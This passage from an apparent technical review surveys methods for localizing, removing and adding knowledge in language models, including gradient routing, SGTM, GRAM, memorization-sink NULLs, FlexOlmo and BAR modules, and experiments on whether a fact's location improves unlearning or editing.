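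Routing a narrow set of examples also draws related knowledge into the assigned weights, including knowledge from examples that nobody labelled, an effect called absorption. Without absorption there would be little reason to mask gradients, because a developer with perfect labels could leave the labelled documents out of the training data. But real filters miss some documents, and an ordinary model learns from them.

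An invented example shows how absorption could work. Suppose a layer must output 5 for the model to make a correct prediction about a virus. The general weights supply 3, and the reserved weights have learned to supply the other 2 from masked training on labelled documents. When the model trains on an unlabelled document about the same virus, its prediction is already right, so the gradient is close to zero and the general weights barely change. Deleting the reserved weights then brings the output back to 3.

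For unlearning, Cloud and colleagues added neurons to a small model and trained it on children's stories. They masked the updates so that selected tokens in stories about forests and trees changed mainly the new neurons. They then deleted these neurons and briefly finetuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed the topic better than every method they compared it with, including filtering. Boglioni and colleagues used the same kind of masking to store the details of their invented people in known weights.

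### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve a small part of every transformer layer for the unwanted topic. In their main experiment this was 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer and one of the 32 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Training then treats three kinds of data differently:

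| Data | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | Whole model | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other topics | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | All weights |

The masking in the first row keeps the topic out of the general weights. The zeroing in the second row trains the model to handle ordinary text without the reserved weights. For unlabelled text, SGTM relies on absorption. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

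SGTM also masks gradients at a different point from the original method. It computes all the gradients normally and then discards those for the general weights. The original method blocks gradients at a layer's output, which stops them from reaching earlier layers and distorts the updates to the reserved weights there. It also lets the second matrix of a feed-forward layer learn from the unwanted data.

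Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM by training a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removing its knowledge of biology. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels. The researchers marked a random 10% of the other articles as safe to keep and treated the rest as unlabelled. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

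Each loss was converted into a compute penalty to make it easier to interpret. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less compute. Good removal gives a high penalty on biology and low penalties elsewhere.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |

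The paper also reports a 6% penalty on general knowledge for SGTM. The filtered models have negative penalties there because they used the freed compute to train on additional general text. SGTM removed more biology than either filter, but it harmed related subjects far more than the narrower filter did. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the last few percent of the topic would be.

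SGTM's removal of biology knowledge was hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues finetuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. This took 92 million biology tokens after SGTM, 13 million after RMU, 85 million with the narrower filter and 92 million with the broader one. The whole Wikipedia dataset held about 137 million biology tokens, so the SGTM model had to learn much of the subject again.

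Part of this resistance could come from SGTM making the model worse in general. To check, the researchers compared the SGTM model with partly trained filtered models that had about the same loss on general knowledge. The SGTM model still took roughly as long to recover as the model trained without biology articles. But its biology loss fell faster at the start, which suggests some of the knowledge was only superficially removed.

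They measured absorption directly in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the reserved weights were zeroed, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the general weights. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In a separate model trained with perfect labels, Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights even with the masks switched off, as expected if absorption occurs.

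### Gradient-routed auxiliary modules

SGTM yields one model with a topic and one without it. A company might want many combinations, such as virology for a vaccine laboratory and cybersecurity for a software firm. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to produce all of them in one training run. Each feed-forward layer becomes a large core network plus a small network, or module, for each specialist topic:

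$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(\mathbf{h}_{\text{in}})$$

Here *E*₁ is the core and *E*₂ to *E*_N are the modules. The switch *m*₁ is always 1, and every other *m*ᵢ is 1 or 0. To serve a user the model without its virology module, the company sets that module's switch to 0.

Three settings control the training:

- **Auxiliary spread, *p*_as.** On specialist text, the core and the matching module both run. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with probability *p*_as.
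- **Core robustness, *p*_cr.** General text always trains the core. With probability *p*_cr, a random module also runs and learns, so that the core works whether modules are on or off.
- **Auxiliary factor, *p*_af.** This sets how often training samples each specialist topic.

Roland and colleagues score models by their compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A score of 1 means the model matches the fully trained ordinary model. In small models trained on children's stories, raising *p*_as from 0 to 1 improved the score on a retained topic from 0.88 to 1.04, but also raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. Letting specialist text train the core therefore helps the model learn the topic but makes the topic harder to remove.

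The table compares GRAM with other methods on these stories. Each branch is a copy of a model trained on the general stories, finetuned on one specialist topic mixed with general stories. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The last column gives the score on removed topics after an attempt to restore them by finetuning.

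| Method | General text | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Fully finetuned branches | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model never trained on a topic still scored 0.78 on it, because children's stories on different subjects share most of their language. GRAM's scores were very close to those of filtering in every column. Finetuning almost completely reversed the effect of MaxEnt.

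The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four specialist domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core. The researchers set *p*_as to 0.5 and *p*_cr to 0.2, and sampled the specialist domains three or four times as often as usual. GRAM and the LoRA branches performed about as well as filtering, which needed five training runs and five times the compute.

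Switching on all four GRAM modules at once left each domain's score about the same, while adding all four LoRA updates generally lowered the scores. This matters if customers need different combinations of modules, since four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations.

GRAM's advantage was larger with incomplete labels. In models with 400 million parameters, Roland and colleagues hid half the labels and let unlabelled text train the core and every module. Removed topics then scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA, because both of those methods had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. To get this result, the researchers had to shrink each module from 10% of the ordinary feed-forward width to 1.25%, so the method may need retuning for data with poor labels.

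They also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three topics. As the models grew, filtering, GRAM and LoRA all left them further behind an ordinary model on the removed topics. Those topics also became harder to restore by finetuning, but partly because the test gave every model the same half-million tokens per topic, which is a much smaller share of a large model's training data.

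The results for the largest models are less certain. The researchers ran each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion was unusually high, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients from small batches. They had sampled specialist text more often to compensate for a weakness in the old procedure, and they kept the higher sampling rate after fixing that weakness.

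### A switch for every article

SGTM and GRAM need separate weights for each topic, which would be impractical for millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) lets documents share weights in different combinations. Its models, called NULLs, build on the approach in *Memorization Sinks*. Each feed-forward layer has a backbone of neurons that every document uses, plus a pool of "sink" neurons. Each source of text gets its own random subset of the pool, generated from the source's name.

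In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons, which every article used, and 8,000 sink neurons, of which each article used 100. Gradients to the backbone are not blocked, so interference between articles is what keeps a fact from one article mostly in the sinks. Updates from every other article disturb the fact in the backbone, but only a small share of articles disturb it in the sinks. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, and the backbone then receives little gradient for it. Facts that appear in many articles still accumulate in the backbone.

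The system removes an article by no longer using that article's sinks. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by replacing them with the sinks of the most similar article, and compared the results with a model retrained without the removed articles. Facts found only in a removed article mostly disappeared, while facts that also appeared elsewhere survived. Both results closely matched retraining. NPO and gradient ascent damaged the shared facts about as fast as they removed the unique ones. The model with sinks averaged 56.0% accuracy on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

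After knowledge of the Harry Potter books was removed from a second model, the model was finetuned on some of their text. It relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them. In an ordinary model unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO), finetuning reversed the removal within ten steps.

But switching off an article's sinks leaves its contents in the weights. Anyone with the weights and the masking code could regenerate the article's subset of sinks from its title and switch them back on. The developer could permanently set these neurons to zero, but in the Wikipedia model each sink neuron is shared by about 75,000 articles (6 million × 100/8,000). Zeroing one article's sinks would remove about 1.25% of every other article's sinks on average, and doing this for 55 articles would zero about half the pool. The Wikipedia design is therefore better suited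 to a company that keeps its model on its own servers than to one that publishes the weights.

### Using a module to add knowledge

For knowledge insertion, a reserved module can hold new material and be switched off to remove it if something goes wrong. Roland and colleagues showed that the module can also be partly active. As they increased the multiplier on the virology module's output from 0 to 1, the model's virology score rose smoothly to about 0.98, while its score on general text stayed flat.

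But a training method that makes knowledge easy to remove may not teach it well. With SGTM's default settings, the Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before the researchers zeroed the reserved weights, so it had never learned the subject well. They then reserved more neurons and let biology text update some shared weights, including the embeddings. With these changes, the penalty was 30% before zeroing and 88% afterwards. Looser masking like this is the better choice when the main goal is to add knowledge.

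The SGTM, GRAM and NULLs experiments had the specialist text available during pretraining, which is rarely the case when someone wants to update a finished model. None of them added a new reserved module to a finished model. The closest evidence in the GRAM study comes from the LoRA branches, which learned their topics after general pretraining and did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment. In another test, Roland and colleagues swapped the two kinds of module, using LoRA matrices in GRAM and small feed-forward networks in the branches. The results depended on the training procedure and hardly at all on the kind of module.

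A removable capability can be added without masked pretraining, at least when the labels are good and there is little specialist data. Roland and colleagues warn that these conditions favour LoRA, which may lack the capacity for longer training. Full finetuning worked slightly better than GRAM on the children's story topics, but it weakened general performance and produced a separate model for each topic.

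FlexOlmo adds larger modules. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed it for organizations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each feed-forward layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and uses a small router to choose which experts process each token.

Each organization starts from the same public model with 7 billion parameters and works in three steps:

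1. Copy the public model's feed-forward layers to make a new expert.
2. Train the new expert on private data alongside the public one, keeping the public expert and the attention layers frozen.
3. Train a vector **r**ᵢ that the router will use to score the expert for a token **x**, by computing **r**ᵢ·**x**.

The organization joins the shared model by contributing the expert and its vector, and withdraws by deleting both. Unless someone has also retuned the router, deletion completely removes the private data's influence, because that data changed no other weights. The frozen public expert matters because every new expert learns to work alongside it. When Shi and colleagues trained four experts without this arrangement, the combined model's mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3.

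In the full experiment, seven experts each trained on 50 billion tokens. Combining them raised the average benchmark score from 42.4 to 51.3 without any joint training, and lightly tuning the router raised it to 52.4. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks.

Ordinary finetuning on one dataset had much worse side effects than FlexOlmo. Continued training on mathematics raised the public model's mathematics score from 8.2 to 53.1 but lowered its score on a group of question-answering and reading tasks from 58.8 to 44.3. FlexOlmo with all its experts scored 48.5 on mathematics and 59.8 on the same group of tasks.

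Shi and colleagues also added a mathematics expert and a code expert to a stronger starting model. They compared the resulting FlexOlmo model with OLMo-2 7B, which had continued from the same checkpoint with an equal training budget. FlexOlmo averaged 52.8 and OLMo-2 averaged 49.8. But FlexOlmo uses 2.5 times as much compute each time it runs, because several experts process each token. Over a long period of use, the extra compute could far exceed what was saved in training.

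### Attaching modules to a finished chatbot

In post-training, developers train a base model, which mainly predicts text, to follow instructions and answer safely. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) adds experts to an already post-trained model with 7 billion parameters. Its method, BAR, trains each expert separately, merges them all and then trains a small router on 5% of the instruction data.

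Freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, did not work well for post-training. Morrison and colleagues suggest that post-training has to change attention patterns and teach the model new tokens, whereas pretraining mainly adds knowledge. They unfroze the embeddings and output matrix during instruction training and all the shared layers during reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When merging the experts, they averaged the different versions of the shared layers.

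The table shows the model's scores as they added one expert at a time.

| Experts attached | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Mathematics | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 | 43.4 |
| + code | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 | 38.5 |
| + tool use | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 40.6 |
| + safety | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |

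Each expert greatly improved performance in its own domain and had little effect on the domains added earlier. However, the original model's chat ability fell by about ten points. The researchers also replaced individual experts with better-trained versions and report that this did not affect performance in the other domains.

BAR's overall score was 49.1, compared with 45.3 for ordinary continued post-training on the same four domains. This comparison favours BAR because its mathematics and code experts also went through an earlier stage of training on large specialist datasets, which the ordinary post-training did not include. A single model retrained with that stage included scored 50.5 overall and 59.6 on code, where BAR scored 49.9.

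BAR saves compute on later updates. If a developer adds four equally large domains one after another, retraining on all the domains so far each time processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domains' worth of data, while training only the new expert processes four. Each BAR run takes somewhat more compute than training an ordinary model on the same data, because the original feed-forward layers run alongside the new expert. Continued finetuning on only the new data also avoids reprocessing the old data, but it risks overwriting older abilities.

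BAR's experts are less removable than FlexOlmo's. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code data changes the shared layers, and averaging spreads those changes through the final model, so deleting an expert would probably leave traces of its training. Freezing the shared layers avoids this but limits what an expert can learn, much as strict masking did in SGTM.

### What has to be decided in advance

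SGTM was tested on models of up to 254 million parameters and NULLs on models of up to 1 billion, far smaller than leading models. SGTM and GRAM were also judged mainly by loss, which may not show whether someone could still get dangerous help from a model. Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation, and Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for NULLs.

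Absorption reduces how many labels developers need, but they still have to choose the topics or sources before pretraining. A NULLs model that treats each publisher as one source cannot cleanly remove a single article. Some topics also overlap too much for any method to separate, as when the same knowledge helps people make vaccines and biological weapons.

If a module is attached after the base model is trained, developers don't have to predict every topic in advance, but the module can isolate only knowledge the base model hasn't already learned. If the base model learned some virology from ordinary web pages, deleting a virology module added later would leave that knowledge in place.

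## Whether knowing the location improves removal or editing

Locators often miss the weights that hold a fact. Even a perfect locator would help only if changing those weights worked better than changing others. Changing them could be better at getting the model to give the intended answer, making a removal last, or sparing other knowledge. Researchers have tested all three since 2023. The choice of location may affect how long a removal lasts even when it makes no difference to the answer.

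### Changing the answer

The ROME paper used causal tracing, averaged over many facts, to decide which layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing also predicts the best layer to edit for an individual fact. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For many facts, the feed-forward layers with the largest effects were outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 16 to 20.

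They then used ROME to write a false answer into each of nine layers in turn. Their rewrite score is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}}}{1-P_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *P* is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises "Italy" from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

A fact's tracing effect at a layer did little to predict how well an edit there would work. If the location mattered, edits would work best for the facts with the largest effects at the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

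Those figures are less decisive than they look. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. Because edits worked at almost every layer, there was little variation in success for tracing to predict, and much of the apparent effect of layer choice probably comes from the failures at layer 28.

But Hase and colleagues also ran experiments in which the layer explained less of the variation. They edited with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of finetuning. Besides writing false answers, they tried erasing the true answer and strengthening it. Across these and two other tasks, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and causal tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The gain was clearest when they trained the model to give the true answer to a noisy prompt, a task that copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little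 practical use.

They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Causal tracing can be wrong about where a fact is, so its failure to guide editing doesn't show that the true location is useless. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by planting the knowledge themselves:

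1. Finetune a model on the TOFU authors it should keep. This model is the ideal result of unlearning.
2. Choose a random 10% of the feed-forward value vectors and train the authors to forget into those vectors alone.
3. Unlearn these authors twice, once by changing only the vectors that hold them and once by changing a different random 10%.

They ran this with four unlearning methods: NPO, DPO, RMU and weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which concentrates on the tokens a model predicts most confidently. To compare each method's full trade-off between forgetting and retention instead of a single result, they blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in 5% steps. At each step they measured how much of an answer the model had to be given before it could complete the rest. The scores below summarize how well each method removed knowledge of some authors while keeping knowledge of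 the others, and higher is better.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, correct region | Llama-3.1-8B, other region | OLMo2-7B, correct region | OLMo2-7B, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The correct region did better than the other region in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. No difference was statistically significant. With five random seeds per setting, a small benefit could have been missed, but a large one would have been visible.

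Existing locators did not help either. Lee and colleagues ran NPO on the top 10% of value vectors chosen by MemFlex, WAGLE or activation size. On both models, a random 10% gave a better trade-off than all three. MemFlex and WAGLE were designed to choose modules and individual weights, so using them to score value vectors may have put them at a disadvantage. But when the researchers reproduced WAGLE's original procedure, which makes 80% of the weights editable, it still did slightly worse than choosing 80% at random.

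A simple example shows why the region might not matter. Suppose learning a fact makes one value vector add 2 to the residual stream. An update can remove this 2 or make another vector active on the same prompt subtract 2. Later layers receive the same sum either way. Lee and colleagues also trained each feed-forward layer to match the output of the ideal model. Changing the other region reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the correct one.

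### Making a removal last

In the example, only the first update erases anything. The second leaves the original contribution in the weights, so later training that weakens the compensating vector could bring the fact back. Testing the model's answers right after unlearning would not reveal this difference.

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether knowing the location improves removal, using invented people whose details they had trained into known weights. They compared SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit with an "oracle" method that used gradient difference, one of the simplest unlearning losses, to change only the weights that held the details to forget.

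They defined localization precision as the probability that a random weight inside the target region shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight outside it. They measured change in several ways and used each method's best result. For email addresses in the 1B model, the oracle scored 0.915, far above SimNPO's 0.515. The oracle presumably fell short of 1 because some of the weights it was allowed to change barely moved.

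The researchers tried to recover the details by finetuning each unlearned model's last two layers on questions about other people whose details it had memorized. They then counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details appeared at least once in 200 attempts. MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked many email addresses, SimNPO fewer, and the oracle the fewest.

The advantage disappeared for the numerical details. SimNPO and the oracle resisted equally well on phone numbers and driver's license numbers. In one comparison, both leaked the driver's license numbers of exactly the same people, which suggests that some people's details are harder to remove. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model, although its precision there was 0.500, the level of chance.

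One possible reason is that email addresses are easier to predict. A model might reconstruct an address from a person's name and the little it retains of the original, but a name doesn't help it predict a phone number. If so, the attack was too weak to distinguish good from poor erasure of phone numbers. Boglioni and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the 7B model, which leaked less than the 1B model under every method.

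The oracle also used a different loss from SimNPO and could change only three of the six groups' regions, about 15% of the weights eligible for masking, whereas SimNPO had no such limit. None of the four methods tested was gradient difference restricted to a random region of the same size, which would have isolated the effect of location, as Lee and colleagues did. The result for email addresses is therefore encouraging evidence, but not proof, that precise removal lasts longer.

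Location might also matter on a coarser scale. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. When a model reads an athlete's name, early feed-forward layers add information about the athlete, including their sport, to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and move it to the position where the model answers. Disabling the extraction would stop the model from correctly completing "plays the sport of", but the sport would still be in the residual stream, so a differently worded question might still elicit it.

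Causal tracing and attribution patching measure how much a component affects the final answer, and Guo and colleagues call this output tracing. It often favoured later layers, which mainly extract facts. To find the lookup layers, they used a different method for each of two datasets:

- **Sports.** The dataset links 1,567 athletes to one of three sports. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to read an athlete's sport from the activations. They selected the feed-forward layers over which its accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.
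- **CounterFact.** Its answers are too varied for a probe with a few categories. The researchers instead used path patching, which alters the signal between two chosen components and leaves other routes alone. They first found the components that write the answer directly into the output, then the feed-forward layers that supply those components with the most useful information.

They finetuned only the selected components, with about the same number of weights for each locator. The table shows accuracy after they tried to make models forget every basketball player. If the forgetting worked, the first and third score columns should be low and the others high.

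| Weights changed | Basketball players | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

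Attribution patching seemed to work perfectly with the original question format, but training the lookup layers did much better on multiple choice. Training the whole model came fairly close to that result. The multiple-choice task also has a shortcut, because none of the athletes to retain plays basketball and a model could succeed by never choosing basketball. The score of 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports, suggests that something like this happened.

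Guo and colleagues also used a harder task that avoids the shortcut. They picked 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the model to give a wrong sport for each. In multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new sport at least 40 percentage points more often than the other edited models. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half these athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the parts chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the original answers, while models edited in the lookup layers recovered only about 20%.

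The evidence against output tracing is stronger than the evidence for targeting the lookup layers. In the relearning test, training the whole model, all the feed-forward layers, or random components was competitive with training the lookup layers. The same test on CounterFact could not show which method worked better, because no model recovered more than 7% of its original answers.

Guo and colleagues also used probes to check what information remained inside the edited models. After editing by output tracing, a probe on some early layers could still identify the original sport almost every time. This is partly expected, because changing a late layer cannot alter the activations in earlier ones. But it confirms that a late edit can change an answer while leaving the underlying information intact.

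These results are more consistent with those of Hase and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing a layer for each fact from its tracing results. The lookup layers are in roughly the same part of the model. Both studies support a general rule about which depth to edit, but neither shows that an editor needs to locate each fact separately.

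### Sparing other knowledge

Tests on the LACUNA models also measured the side effects of each removal. These are the results for email addresses in the 7B model. "Answers to keep" are details of a different kind about other people, and the change in MMLU is in percentage points.

| Method | Forgotten addresses, tokens still correct | Answers to keep, tokens correct | Probability of answers to keep | Change in MMLU | Localization precision |
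|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | 1.5% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

Only the oracle removed the addresses while keeping the model confident in the other answers and preserving its general knowledge. Across all four kinds of personal detail, SimNPO lowered this model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5. The gap was much smaller on the 1B model, where SimNPO lowered the score by at most 2.9 points.

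The oracle's low MMLU losses may not be due to having the right location, because MemFlex also lost no more than 1.5 points on the 7B model, with a precision of 0.500. Limiting how much of the model an update can change may be enough to protect general knowledge, even when the update is confined to the wrong part. MemFlex did much worse on confidence, though. It still ranked the right tokens first in the answers to keep, but gave those answers a probability close to zero.

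Lee and colleagues chose both regions in their experiments at random, so there was no reason for one to carry more of the retained knowledge than the other, and moving an update between them could not be expected to reduce side damage. Moving an update should help only if some parts of the model are more closely tied to the retained knowledge than others.

Interpretability researchers use "entanglement" to mean how much structure the knowledge to forget shares with the knowledge to keep. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested its effect by training six models on English Wikipedia, each with 254 million parameters. The models differed in how far they separated biology from other topics.

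Wybitul and colleagues separated the topics using selective gradient masking (SGTM), which steers updates from biology articles into reserved weights. One model trained normally throughout. The others used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. Unlike SGTM's developers, the researchers did not delete the reserved weights afterwards, because they only wanted models with different internal structures.

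They checked the result by averaging each article's final-layer activations into one vector, then comparing the vectors for biology with those for other topics. On all three measures of separation they used, the two groups moved further apart as the share of SGTM steps rose, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. Two groups of non-biology articles, which SGTM had treated alike, also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

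Next they ran three unlearning methods on every model without giving the methods any information about the reserved weights. The methods were WGA, RMU and weight divergence regularization (WDR), which finetunes on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. They compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

| Method | Retain cost in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled | Consistency |
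|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times higher | Models split clearly into two groups |
| RMU | About 4 times higher | One model out of order |
| WDR | About 1.3 times higher | Error bars overlap |

The retain cost is the rise in loss on unrelated topics. The WGA result is the most useful, because RMU did so little damage to unrelated topics that a fourfold difference hardly matters in practice. WGA also did about four times as much damage to knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science in the most entangled model. These subjects are close to biology and were outside the retain set. RMU showed no clear pattern on these subjects, and the WDR results were in the expected order but again too close to tell apart.

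This is good evidence that a model's structure affects how hard unlearning is, since the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that entanglement alone is responsible. SGTM also concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of weights, so the models differed in localization too. Their biology losses also differed before unlearning, and an equal rise in loss may not remove an equal share of each model's biology knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement by itself.

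The experiment also did not test whether the biology knowledge came back after further training. Separating topics well could make knowledge easier to remove from a model without making the removal more permanent.

### Scoring the update instead of the location

A locator shows where knowledge is stored, but unlearning it requires knowing what will happen if certain weights change. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these. They taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts, teaching each fact by training either the model's own weights or an added LoRA module. A locator identified which of the two held each fact with an AUROC of 0.981, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

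They then unlearned 36 of these facts with NPO, trying both sets of weights for each fact and allowing about 6 million weights to change each time. Changing the LoRA module worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. Changing the set that actually held the fact worked better for only 17.

The locator's score of 17 out of 36 is close to chance mostly because LoRA almost always won. The researchers tested the locator on 18 pairs, which suggests that each set of weights held half the facts. If so, even a perfect locator would pick LoRA for only 18 facts, and because LoRA won 35 times out of 36, it would be right only 17 or 19 times. The experiment shows that ease of training can matter more than a fact's location, but not that location is irrelevant when the candidates are equally easy to train, such as two groups of neurons in the same layer.

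For that choice, Qian and colleagues propose the Intervention Score. It estimates how a small step of the actual unlearning update would affect the model if only one group of weights could change. In their main tests, each group is one value vector in a feed-forward layer. For a group *g* and a diagnostic loss *q*, the predicted effect is

$$e_{g,q}=-\,\nabla_g \ell_q\cdot\mathbf{u}_g$$

where ∇_gℓ_q is the gradient of the diagnostic loss for that group's weights. The update subtracts a small multiple of **u**_g from those weights. The researchers use four sets of examples: the knowledge to forget (F), the knowledge to retain (R), other behaviour to protect (P) and neutral text (N). They arrange the signs so that a positive effect means forgetting for F and damage for R and P. The score subtracts the larger of the two damage effects from the forgetting effect, counting the damage as zero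 if neither is positive, and divides the result by the size of the effect on neutral text:

$$s(g)=\frac{\text{forgetting}-\text{larger damage}}{\text{size of neutral effect}+\epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. An invented example, ignoring ε, shows how the parts work together:

| Group | Forgetting | Damage to retained knowledge | Damage to protected behaviour | Effect on neutral text | Score |
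|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 6 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |

Changing group B would remove the most knowledge, but it would also damage much of what the model should keep. Group C seems harmless on the retain set, but its large effect on neutral text suggests that changing it would disturb the model broadly. The method therefore chooses group A first and continues down the ranking until it reaches the limit on how many weights it can edit.

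MemFlex and WAGLE also compare forget and retain gradients. The Intervention Score differs because it uses the update that the chosen loss would make, so its ranking changes with the loss. On a dataset derived from TOFU, only about a quarter of the groups selected for NPO were also selected for SimNPO.

The best choice of weights can also change as the model trains, so the full method tests changes to its selection late in the run. After 160 of 200 steps on the TOFU data, it swaps 1% of the groups in a 20-step trial. If the trial goes well enough, it compares swaps of up to 10% and keeps the best. Revising the selection improved the final score only slightly in most tests.

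The final score is the amount of forgetting minus the side damage. On TOFU, the full method beat random selection by only 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO. It beat WAGLE by 0.136 and 0.298, so random selection also beat WAGLE by a wide margin. Random selection beat seven of the nine other selection methods with both losses. This agrees with what Lee and colleagues found on TOFU.

On LACUNA's 7B model, the pattern reversed. The table gives the scores for random selection and four selection methods from a comparison of ten. Projected Causal selects using causal analysis, and FILA selects using a measure of each weight's importance.

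| Selection method | NPO | Rank with NPO | SimNPO | Rank with SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Causal | 6.54 | 1 | 1.33 | 8 |
| MemFlex | 6.37 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| WAGLE | 6.25 | 3 | 1.47 | 7 |
| FILA | 5.36 | 8 | 1.61 | 2 |
| Random | 5.11 | 9 | 1.04 | 10 |

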